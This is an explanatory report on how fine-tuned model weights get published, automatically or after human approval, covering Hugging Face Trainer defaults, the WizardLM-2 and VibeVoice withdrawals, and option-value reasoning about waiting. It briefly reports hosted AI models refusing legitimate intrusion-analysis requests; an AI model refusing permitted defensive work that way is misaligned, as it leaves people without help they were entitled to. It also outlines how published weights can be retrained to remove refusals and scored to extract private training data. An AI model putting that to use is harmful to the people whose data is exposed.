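# Publishing Fine-Tuned Model Weights: Human Release Decisions and Automatic Publication

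## Publishing a fine-tuned model, by decision or automatically

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on new data, usually to make it better at a narrower job, such as answering a company's support questions or summarising court judgments. It produces a set of files containing the model's weights. The developer can keep the files private, run the model as a service, or publish the files for anyone to download. If the files are public, a person may have looked at that particular model and decided to release it, or the training software may have uploaded it without anyone looking at it, because of a setting someone switched on weeks earlier. The difference matters because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

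### Weights, checkpoints and hubs

A model's *weights* are the learned numbers it uses to compute its output. Large models have billions of them. Training changes these numbers in many small steps, each making the output fit a batch of examples slightly better. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Fine-tuning outside the large laboratories usually starts from one of these models.

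Instead of changing every weight, many developers train an *adapter*, a small file of weight changes that a user combines with the base model to get the fine-tuned one. In the most common design, the change to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the fine-tuned model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 16, the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than 1 per cent as many. An adapter is useless without its base model, but if the base model is already public, publishing the adapter amounts to publishing the fine-tuned model.

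Training software saves the weights at intervals because runs can crash and later weights are not always better than earlier ones. Each saved copy is called a *checkpoint*. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may be a poor model, and the developer may have wanted it only as a fallback, but anyone who has the file can run it like any other model.

A *hub* is a public site from which people download models. The best known is the Hugging Face Hub, which hosts more than 2 million models by Hugging Face's own count; ModelScope is another. Each model on the Hugging Face Hub has a repository, a version-controlled folder that holds the weights, some configuration files and usually a model card, a page describing what the model is for and where it fails. Version control preserves earlier versions when someone uploads a new one. *Sharing*, Hugging Face's guide to uploading models, shows how to load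 a model from an earlier point in the repository's history.

Repositories can be public or private. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, other users cannot find a private repository in searches or copy it, and they get a "not found" error if they visit its address. Uploading a model to a private repository therefore only stores it. The model is published when outsiders can download it, and moving it from private storage to that point is *promotion*.

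A model can also be open to the public without being downloadable. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The most important distinction here is between hosted and downloadable models. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers. Users reach it through a web page or programming interface and receive its output but never the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse, limit the rate of requests and cut users off. When a model is downloadable, users hold the weights themselves. Solaiman considers this better for outside research but worse for control, because the developer can hardly track what people do with the model and users can weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. Access is still somewhat limited by size, since ordinary consumer hardware cannot run the largest models. Developers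 sometimes widen access in steps, which is called *staged release*. In 2019, for example, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from small to large, over nine months.

### What the Trainer uploads, and when

Many developers fine-tune models with Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library. Its `Trainer` class runs the training loop, saves checkpoints and can upload them to the Hub. The defaults below come from the *Trainer* reference page, and the upload rules were the same in the documentation for version 5.11.0, from June 2026.

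Before a model is published, the Trainer saves checkpoints of it to disk, by default every 500 training steps. It keeps all of them unless the developer sets a limit. Evaluation during training is off by default (`eval_strategy` is `"no"`), so the Trainer saves checkpoints whether or not anyone has measured the model's quality.

Uploading is off as well: `push_to_hub` is `False`, and a developer who leaves it alone sends no weights to the Hub. Setting it to `True` ties uploading to saving. What goes up, and when, then depends on `hub_strategy`, which has four values:

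- `"end"` uploads the model only at the end of training, when the final save takes place.
- `"every_save"`, the default, uploads the model, its configuration and a draft model card each time the Trainer saves, and once more when training ends.
- `"checkpoint"` does the same and also uploads the latest checkpoint to a separate subfolder, so that the developer can resume an interrupted run from it.
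- `"all_checkpoints"` uploads every checkpoint to a folder of its own.

The uploads run in the background so they do not delay training. If one is still in progress at the next save, the Trainer skips that save's upload unless the developer has configured it otherwise.

Unless the developer names a repository, the Trainer uploads the model to one under the user's own account, named after the output folder. It uses the access token saved on the machine by an earlier login, so the user sees no prompt during the upload.

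The `hub_private_repo` setting determines whether a new repository is public or private. It defaults to `None`, which makes the repository public unless the account belongs to an organisation whose own default is private. Organisations can choose public by default, private by default or private only, but Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* page lists that choice as a feature of the paid Team and Enterprise plans. New repositories on personal accounts are public by default.

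Put together, two lines are enough to publish an untested model:

```python
args = TrainingArguments(
    output_dir="support-assistant",
    push_to_hub=True,
)
```

Suppose a developer trains with these settings on 8,000 examples, using one graphics processor and a personal account that has no repository of that name yet. By default, the Trainer processes 8 examples per step and goes through the data three times, so the run takes 3,000 steps. At step 500, it saves a checkpoint and begins to upload it. When the upload finishes, a public repository holds an unevaluated model that is one sixth of the way through training. Up to five more versions follow. If the run crashes at step 700 and the developer does nothing, the step-500 model stays online.

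The first line only names a folder, and `push_to_hub=True` is the one setting that publishes the model. A developer could use it without expecting any of this. Hugging Face's *Sharing* guide (version 5.15.1, as of August 2026) says the Trainer pushes a model "directly to the Hub after training", and its sample code sets an output folder and `push_to_hub=True`, with no other upload option. The guide does not mention uploads during a run. *Sharing pretrained models*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, does describe them, with an example that saves and uploads the model after every pass over the data.

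Users have run into the visibility default too. In a thread on the company's forum, *Save model to private by default via push_to_hub()*, a user whose model had been uploaded publicly from a notebook asked how to prevent this and was told to set `hub_private_repo` to `True`. The setting has to be in place before training starts, and it has no effect on a repository that already exists, so a developer who reuses a public repository publishes the new model regardless. In another thread, *How to push trained models and save it privately on hub?*, a user instead tried to pass `private=True` in the upload command at the end of the run, and the command failed with an error. The failed command uploaded nothing, but if `push_to_hub` had been on during the run, the earlier saves would already have been uploaded.

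Two threads are anecdotes, and they don't show how often developers publish by accident. There are also reasons for the defaults. Hugging Face built its Hub for sharing, and in the same course chapter it encourages everyone who trains a model to contribute it, because even a very specialised one can save other people time and computing power. Uploading during training also protects against a lost machine, though that doesn't require a public repository, and Hugging Face now also offers "storage buckets", which it recommends for training checkpoints among other things. Sentence Transformers, a library for training text-comparison models, has the same upload defaults, according to SBERT's *Training Arguments* page. But the public default isn't technically necessary. In an older 2.x version of Swift, a fine-tuning library for ModelScope, the upload function defaults to `private=True`, according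 to *Source code for swift.hub.push_to_hub*.

### Three arrangements

The two-line configuration is an example of *publication on saving*. The training program writes the weights and a public upload follows, regardless of whether the model is any good or does anything its developer would not want.

Under *publication on passing tests*, software keeps the weights private while it runs a fixed set of tests on them, then publishes the models that pass without anyone reviewing them individually. This takes little extra code on the Hugging Face Hub. The pipeline can upload the model to a private repository, run the tests and, if the model passes, make the repository public with a function in Hugging Face's Python library.

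In the third arrangement, *publication on a person's approval*, a named person or group has to approve each model before it becomes public. Tests would normally run too, but passing them isn't sufficient.

The first two are both *automatic publication*, because no person approves the particular model. Some faults, such as the upload of half-trained checkpoints, belong only to publication on saving and are not objections to automatic publication in general. The arguments for automation mostly support the version with tests.

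The Trainer has an option that comes close to a minimal test before publication. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* page describes `save_strategy="best"`, which saves a checkpoint only when a chosen measure improves. The page's example uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training. With uploading switched on, only checkpoints that beat the previous best would reach the Hub, apart from the first, which has nothing to beat. Such a pipeline tests usefulness but not safety, because low perplexity on support questions doesn't show whether the model will also help someone write malware.

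People make decisions in all three arrangements. Someone who sets `push_to_hub=True` before a run decides about a model that does not exist yet, and someone who writes the tests and chooses the pass mark sets a rule for all future models. Of the three, only approval is a decision about particular weights, made after they exist. Developers also commonly finish a run, try the model out and upload it by hand. That is a human decision about a particular model too, but the trial is a habit rather than a gate if nothing would have stopped the developer from skipping it.

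### Release gates and access gates

A *release gate* is a point in the pipeline that a model cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. The conditions may be test results, a person's approval, or both. A release that requires approval by a named person or group is a *human-gated release*. A model that is published automatically when it is saved does not pass through a release gate.

On Hugging Face's Hub, a "gated" model is one that users need permission to download. Hugging Face says a common use is letting a selected group preview a research model before it becomes public. This kind of gate is an *access gate*, which controls who may download a model that is already on a hub, whereas a release gate controls whether the model is put on the hub.

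Human review and an access gate can each exist without the other. A team may review a model for a month and then publish it to everyone, or a training script may upload every checkpoint to a gated repository, so that approved users receive weights no one on the team has examined. Once a user has been approved, the gate is also a weaker protection than review. Solaiman calls the gating of downloadable systems unreliable as a technical mechanism because the developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients share the weights without permission, though she adds that it still creates some barrier.

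### A team with 200 models a year

In this hypothetical example, a small team fine-tunes open-weight models for many uses and produces about 200 a year, or roughly four a week. It wants to share its work on a public hub and has to decide how each model gets published there.

If the team uses the two-line configuration above and every run takes 3,000 steps, the Trainer saves six times per run, or 1,200 times a year. Publishing on every save would put up to 1,200 sets of weights online, about 1,000 of them from unfinished runs. If publication depended on passing tests, software would test the 200 finished models and publish those that passed, while the team wrote the tests and investigated failures. If publication required a person's approval, someone would have to approve or reject about four models a week, with cover for holidays, and finished models would stay in private storage until then.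 The team could also combine these arrangements, for example by letting software publish a retrained translation model but having a person review any model trained on medical or security data.

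## What can and cannot be undone after publication

A team that regrets its publishing rule can change it for the next model, but it can't undo an earlier release, because deleting the repository doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines.

### What "irreversible" means

Publishing weights becomes *irreversible* when someone outside the publisher's control has a complete copy, meaning every file needed to run the model. After that, the publisher has no certain way to stop outsiders from running it. A publisher who deletes a repository before anyone has downloaded it has undone the publication. But the publisher usually can't be sure that no one has a copy, so for practical purposes, control ends when the repository becomes public.

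This definition is about possession rather than harm, so it covers dangerous and useless models alike. Deletion can still do some good under it by slowing the spread of copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, nobody can roll back all existing copies of published weights, but removing them from a hosting platform is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated users can look for a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

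Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the operator of a hosted model can watch for misuse, cut users off, update safety filters after release, and shut the system down. The publisher of weights has at best a weak substitute for each of these powers.

| Aim | Operator of a hosted model | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Shuts down the service, which ends outside use | Deletes the repository, which ends downloads from it but leaves existing copies working |
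| Stop one user | Closes the account | Can refuse further downloads if the repository has an access gate |
| Correct a fault | Replaces the model for every user at once | Uploads a new version, which users may ignore |
| Change the terms | Applies new terms to all further use | Applies new terms to new downloads |
| Notice misuse | Can examine requests and output | Sees a download count and whatever people report |

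The operator of a hosted model can't take back text the model has already produced, and a user it bans may open another account. But it can act on misuse it discovers. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting the developer. OpenAI has a commercial reason to argue this because it sells hosted access, but the technical point holds. When it later published two open-weight models, it acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access if attackers retrained them.

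Publishing corrected weights does not replace every copy of the faulty ones. On Hugging Face, the faulty version stays in the repository's history unless the publisher removes it. Users who have set their software to load that version will keep loading it, and users with local copies may never learn of the correction.

A new licence doesn't withdraw permission already given. Many developers publish under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose text describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable, so people who received the model under those terms keep their permission when the publisher switches to stricter ones. A licence is also unlikely to stop people who intend to break the law.

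A download count can understate or overstate how much people use a model, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open language models, gives reasons for both errors. The count can be too low because a company can download a model once and serve it to many customers from its own machines. Cloud services also keep local copies, and some traffic goes through other hubs such as ModelScope. The count can be too high because bots and automated software tests can download the same small model repeatedly without anyone using it.

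### WizardLM-2, April 2024

In mid-April 2024, a Microsoft research group based in Beijing published a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within hours. The most capable model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Posting as WizardLM on Hugging Face, the group announced that the weights of the 8x22B and 7B models were available under the Apache 2.0 licence and that a 70B model would follow within days.

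Then the files disappeared, and a user commented under the announcement that they had been gone for about 20 minutes and asked if they would be back. WizardLM apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test because it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process. This test checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise offensive text. The team promised to finish the test and re-release the model as soon as possible.

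The missing step may have included human approval as well as a test. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited an employee familiar with the process. By that account, Microsoft's policies required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any AI model before publication, and the board tested whether models could carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. If the account is right, Microsoft already required human approval, but a team that forgot the rule could still upload a model without it.

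According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people downloaded the model in the hours before Microsoft removed it, then re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

Some of those copies lasted. *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the user alpindale's re-upload of the model its developer had withdrawn, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Volunteers also maintained the documentation. On 16 April 2024, xzuyn proposed in *Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine* that the links on alpindale's page point to archived copies, and alpindale accepted the change the same day. Others made compressed versions that need less memory. When one of these disappeared, MJHAU asked why in *Why was WizardLM-2-8x22B-i1-GGUF removed?* The answer was that a software bug had lowered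 the quality of some compressed models and that a new version was queued.

Access through hosting companies has been less durable. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, still has a page for *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, but no provider offers the model there. The Microsoft team had promised a re-release, but the next post on its Hugging Face page, about three months after the withdrawal, announced a research paper instead.

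None of these sources reports what a toxicity test found or would have found. The case is good evidence that copies persist even after a quick withdrawal, but not that the copies hurt anyone.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into speech with up to four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code, explaining in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. It kept a link to the weights of a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face account, but someone had already copied it. According to *vibevoice-models*, a mirror that offers the larger model, its files come from a community copy uploaded on 4 September, one day before the removal.

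Another uploader took the weights in *VibeVoice 7B* from Microsoft's own ModelScope repository rather than from Hugging Face. The uploader notes that Microsoft had used the MIT licence, which permits redistribution. This is the uploader's interpretation, not a court's, but it is a common one. Under it, a company that publishes under a permissive licence has authorised re-uploads in advance.

### Hard cases

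Someone may or may not have copied a repository that was public for ten minutes, depending partly on its size. On a connection of one gigabit per second, an adapter downloads in seconds, and ten minutes is just enough for the 60.8 GiB of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI published in August 2025. WizardLM-2 8x22B would take longer than ten minutes, because its 141 billion parameters take up about 280 gigabytes at two bytes each.

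Attention is the other factor in whether someone downloads a model before it is removed. If downloads arrive independently at a steady rate of *r* per minute, the chance of at least one in *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−rt). For a model with 200 downloads spread evenly over a year, the chance of one in any ten minutes is about 0.4 per cent. At the rate of alpindale's re-upload, 9,808 in a month, it is about 90 per cent. Real downloads are less evenly spread, and people watch the accounts of well-known developers. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* reports that, just before the gpt-oss release, developers spotted repositories bearing the models' names under accounts that included OpenAI staff. The repositories soon disappeared, but a configuration file had leaked. The report is thin and concerns a configuration file rather than weights, but it suggests how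 closely people watch for releases of this kind.

An adapter's publisher may lose control of the fine-tuned model some time after release. Someone who downloads an adapter for a private base model doesn't yet have the complete fine-tuned model. If the base model is later published or leaks, every saved copy of the adapter becomes usable, and the publisher can't prevent this. An adapter for an open-weight model is usable as soon as it is downloaded.

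Limiting access to approved users delays the publisher's loss of control over the weights. While only those users have the weights, the publisher knows whom to ask to delete them and can hold the users to the terms they accepted. A single leak is enough to end this control. In early 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. After that, people could get the weights even if Meta refused their applications.

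If almost nobody downloaded a model, the publisher may well have succeeded in taking it back. But some accounts copy models in bulk, so a model can remain available elsewhere even if nobody took a particular interest in it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a student developer who had put more than 26,000 converted models on Hugging Face.

The protection that a model's large size provides weakens over time, partly because the weights can be compressed. OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits per parameter, which lets it run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. At that rate, WizardLM-2 8x22B would shrink from about 280 GB to about 75 GB, with some loss of quality. People can also rent hardware or use a hosting company that has the weights. As the OpenRouter listing shows, companies may lose interest and stop hosting a model, and casual users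 then lose access even though the files are still online. Someone willing to pay for the hardware can still run the model.

### Which harms persist

The most familiar worry is that anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The publisher can't restore the refusals afterwards, and restricting access to the original repository no longer helps once someone has a copy. How easily this retraining works, and how much a fine-tuned model adds to what people could already do, are separate questions.

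Private training data can make even an otherwise harmless model harmful to publish. Suppose the 8,000 examples used to train the support assistant described earlier include real customer messages with names and addresses. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, especially passages they have seen several times, and that assistant's training run goes through its data three times. The model may reproduce a memorised passage when someone types its opening words. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of passages of GPT-2's training text word for word, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

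Researchers have extracted personal data from a model's training set using only the model's output and the probabilities it assigned to words, so hosting a model instead of publishing its weights doesn't remove the danger. But a hosted service can limit the number of requests, hide the probabilities and filter out text that looks like personal data. Someone with the weights can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, without anyone monitoring them.

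Having the base model as well helps the attacker further. For a piece of text *x*, the attacker can calculate

score(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

where p(x) is the probability a model assigns to the text. A high score means that fine-tuning made the text more likely than before, which suggests that it, or something close to it, was in the new data. An attacker who knows a customer's name could score a list of possible addresses and see which comes out on top. The result is a clue and not proof. Fine-tuning on support messages makes all support messages more likely, including ones the model never saw, and many individual records leave no trace that anyone could recover.

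If a customer asks the company to delete her data after publication, the company can remove her messages and train a new model without them. Downloaded copies of the old model will still contain whatever it memorised about her. To avoid this, a company has to act before publication, by removing personal details from the training data or testing whether the model outputs them.

Flaws can also spread to models that other people build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who use open-weight models in their own systems inherit the models' flaws, such as vulnerability to attack. Correcting the original model doesn't change the weights of fine-tuned versions that others have already published. Each developer would have to notice the correction and repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model.

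A flaw in a popular base model could affect many people. Constellation Research, quoting a report by Hugging Face, puts the number of derivatives of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 151,448, with another 180 to 210 repositories appearing per day in the first seven months of 2026. These figures indicate how far a flaw could spread, but not whether any particular flaw did, since derivatives come from different versions and further training can either weaken or preserve a flaw. Most models have far fewer derivatives. In the data behind *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 52 of 4,121 models accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tuned models. A small team's fine-tuned model will usually have few derivatives or none.

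### Most published models attract little interest

A strong objection to these concerns is that a publisher's inability to recall a model doesn't matter much if hardly anyone downloads it or a better one replaces it within months. In either case, the publisher would never have needed to recall it.

Data from the Hugging Face Hub mostly support the premise. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) found that about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 total downloads, while the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* found even greater concentration in somewhat older data, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80 per cent of downloads. theCUBE Research, reporting on newer figures, says 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

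That last figure doesn't fit well with "about half". A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so if half of 2 million models had passed 200 downloads by the spring, the Hub would have had to grow to almost 7 million models for them to make up only 14.4 per cent. The two counts probably use different methods or cover different sets of models. On either figure, a small team should expect little traffic for most of what it publishes. The weaknesses of download counts don't change this much. The count for any one model may be misleading, but *The ATOM Report* found that Hugging Face's downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data available.

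Re-uploads are a more direct test, since nobody will bother to preserve a model that nobody wants. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. It concludes from this that such models persist even if the original is taken down.

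One producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9. Many originals may have no copies at all. The average is probably too high for ordinary fine-tuned models, such as support assistants or court summarisers, because the models counted here are ones people go looking for. 10a Labs also did not follow a set of deleted models to see how many survived. It inferred its conclusion from the copies being spread over different accounts, file formats and sites.

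Many of the copies also depend on the same few accounts, since three accounts made 52 per cent of them. One of these, with 936 copies, had disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models by the time 10a Labs published its findings. Losing such an account removes hundreds of copies from the site at once, but it does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice are weaker counterexamples to the objection than they appear, because they have a selection problem of their own. Both came from Microsoft and drew attention at once, and people had a reason to save them. The withdrawal of an obscure adapter goes unreported. The two cases do show that a model can stay in demand after its developer has abandoned it. By July 2026, WizardLM-2 had many newer rivals, but its re-upload still had thousands of downloads a month, though some may have come from bots.

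Losing control of the weights probably does little harm for most models and a great deal for a few. A publisher can often guess which kind it has from its own reputation and from what the model can do. A model that gives bad advice does little damage if it has only a dozen users, and less once they move to a better one. Low demand is less reassuring if the weights contain personal data, because a single download can expose a customer's home address, even after the model is out of date.

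## Whether irreversibility is a reason to wait

A team that keeps a model private can still publish it later, but it can't take back weights it has published. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and roads worked out what this difference is worth. Their reasoning also applies to model weights, but it favours waiting only under certain conditions.

### Option value

People who decide whether to take an irreversible step by comparing the average outcome of taking it with the average outcome of never taking it will act too often if more information about the consequences will arrive later. This is true even if they have no particular dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this for the development of natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example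 of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

The simple comparison leaves out a third choice, which is to wait, learn more and then decide. A decision-maker who waits can go ahead on good news and stop on bad news, which would come too late for someone who had already gone ahead. Economists call the value of this flexibility *quasi-option value*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the amount by which the expected value of waiting exceeds the better of the two immediate commitments. Writers on finance use the related term *real option* for the ability to make an investment later.

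Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, but the decision-maker weighs that benefit against the costs as usual, so an irreversible step can still be worth taking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original 1974 paper on this point.

### Releasing now or waiting

Suppose a team has finished a fine-tuned model and expects releasing it to bring a benefit of 100 if it is harmless. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is harmful, in which case releasing it would bring no benefit and cause a permanent loss of 1,000. The team can release the model now or first run a test that shows for certain whether it is harmful. Waiting for the test would reduce the benefit of releasing a harmless model from 100 to 95.

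- Release now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45
- Wait, then release only if the model is harmless: 0.95 × 95 = 90.25

Waiting is worth about twice as much to the team as releasing now, which is worth 45. Waiting gives up 4.75 of expected benefit but avoids an expected loss of 50, so the quasi-option value is 45.25. If the team compared releasing only with never releasing, it would release, because 45 is better than nothing.

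Changing one assumption at a time shows what this result depends on.

| Situation | Release now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | 90.25 |
| Withdrawal caps the loss at 20 | 94 | 90.25 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 45 | 40.25 |
| The chance of harm is 0.1 per cent | 98.9 | 94.9 |

In the second row, the team can release the model, see what happens and withdraw it if necessary. An operator that hosts a model and can shut it down is roughly in this position. In the third row, the team faces the same gamble later, with less to gain. In the fourth, harm is so unlikely that avoiding it isn't worth the delay.

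If *p* is the chance of harm, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the delay, waiting for a perfect test is better than releasing now when

pL > (1 − p)c

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the benefit, because if the model is harmless, the team gets most of the benefit whether or not it waits. If harm would mean a loss of 1,000 and delay a loss of 5, the break-even chance of harm is about 1 in 200.

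The loss from waiting depends mainly on the length of the delay. If the benefit of 100 would arrive evenly over a year, a delay of about 18 days would lose 5 of it. An overnight test would lose about 0.27, and would be worth waiting for even if only 1 model in 3,600 were harmful. So for most models, a quick automatic test is justified at a much lower probability of harm than a slow review. The calculation is the same whether the information comes from software or a person, so it doesn't settle who should decide.

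If each model has a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, the team with 200 models a year gives up about 1,000 in benefit over the year by holding every one for 18 days, and avoids an expected loss of 200. The team would do better to release most of its models after a quick test and hold back only those with a much higher chance of harm.

Real tests also make mistakes. With the original 5 per cent chance of harm, waiting would still be worth 65.25 if the test caught half of the harmful models and never stopped a harmless one. But if the test also led the team to permanently reject a quarter of the harmless models, waiting would be worth about 42.7, less than releasing now. A team therefore needs to know how often its test flags harmless models as well as how often it misses harmful ones.

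### What a delay has to produce

The third row of the table describes a common way for a delay to fail. The OECD chapter likewise says that waiting is no help if the uncertainty can't be resolved. A model that sits in a private repository because no one has time to look at it loses value without getting any safer. A delay helps only if someone is using it to learn something that could change the decision.

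Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without taking the irreversible step from information they can get only by taking it. Oil under the seabed is an example of the second kind, since a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to sell. If publishing were the only way to learn about a model, that would be a reason to publish. Both kinds matter for model weights. A team can find out privately whether its support assistant repeats customers' addresses or helps with malware, but it has to publish the weights to find out what thousands of strangers will build with them.

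Even then, the amount of exposure needed matters. A team can learn from a few outside testers, or from users of a hosted version, without publishing the weights, much as an oil company can learn about a field from an exploratory well. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, treats a limited pilot as a third choice between full deployment and waiting. A pilot uses resources but teaches the company about its own situation, which waiting alone doesn't. The study also cites earlier work warning that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A pilot whose organisers have already promised to publish the weights doesn't meet the last condition.

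*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies real options theory to AI products to explain why they go through long periods without updates, then bursts of reversible patches and, more rarely, changes that are harder to undo. By the same logic, a developer would update a hosted model often and publish weights less often, after more thought.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced a delay, citing safety concerns, before publishing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Zhang describes one of the company's pre-release tests, which covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and other open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well. These results could have supported either decision, because the model was highly capable in a dangerous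 area but publishing it would add less to what people could already download. The test gave OpenAI useful information, but the delay did not prevent the release.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues for caution with the most capable models, points out that improvements after release can make a model much more capable than it appeared in its first safety evaluation. The published weights stay the same, but people may train copies further or connect them to better tools. In the example above, this means that no test before publication is perfect, but that isn't by itself a reason to wait longer, because another month of the same tests won't show what people will invent next year.

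Quasi-option value may also matter less than the ordinary estimates in the calculation. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this effect was considerably less important than standard questions of valuation, such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. The same may well be true of model releases. In the example, lowering the chance of harm from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent reverses the decision, and few teams could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth.

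### What withholding costs

The only downside of waiting considered so far is a small, predictable loss of benefit. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that waiting can also mean missing an important opportunity altogether, and that reversibility is a matter of degree.

The risk of missing an opportunity can make releasing now the better choice. With a 1 per cent chance of harm and the other numbers as before, waiting is worth 94.05 and releasing now is worth 89. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a rival model takes over the whole market during the delay, the value of waiting falls to about 84.6. With a 5 per cent chance of harm and the same risk from a rival, waiting would still be much better than releasing now.

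The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review cited above, describes benefits that developers give up by withholding weights. Published weights let smaller developers build a wider range of applications with technology they couldn't afford to create. In the longer term, the frameworks of companies that publish weights often become industry standards. If a company waits too long, others may have already built their products around a competitor's model, and publishing later won't easily reverse that.

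Withholding can also leave people without a tool in an emergency. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes how Hugging Face responded to an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused requests containing real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey cautions that nobody compared the models under controlled conditions or measured how much GLM 5.2 contributed. The case shows the value of having some capable open-weight model available, but not that any particular new model should be public.

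The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs while governments wait for better science is also irreversible. When both choices have permanent effects, the irreversibility of one is not enough to decide between them. Delaying the release of most fine-tuned models has no such permanent effect. If a team publishes its court summariser three weeks late, users go without it for those three weeks.

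### Whom a delay holds back

A delay may hold some groups back more than others. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere and defenders can't, withholding the weights could weaken the people it is meant to protect. Commey studies this possibility in a preprint first written in July 2026.

The model assumes that each group is trying to get an adequate substitute for the withheld AI. It might steal the weights, train its own model on the output of a hosted one, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release. Each group succeeds at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it has a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). Publication raises that chance to 1. If *q* is the usefulness of the model to the group, publication adds

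q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability at time *t*. The faster a group can find a substitute, the less publication gives it. In the table below, *q* is the same for every group and λ has Commey's baseline values. For opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, λ is close to zero.

| Group | λ | Average time to a substitute | Added at one year | Added at two years |
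|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | very long | nearly q | nearly q |

Publication therefore adds more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers such as states and organised criminals. The gap isn't large, and it depends on how useful the model is to each side. At one year, sophisticated attackers gain more if the model is over 1.28 times as useful to them as to defenders. Commey's full baseline assumes a usefulness of 1.10 for these attackers and 0.95 for defenders, which narrows the gap to gains of about 0.43 and 0.47 respectively. Attackers can also gain more if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, this makes publication add about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders.

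Two further terms in Commey's analysis can outweigh the defenders' advantage. The first is the gain to opportunistic attackers, who get almost the full value of the model because they lack the skill or money to get a substitute. Each may do less damage, but there may be many of them. The second term covers permanent losses. Commey therefore concludes only that some groups gain more than others from publication, not that publication is the better policy.

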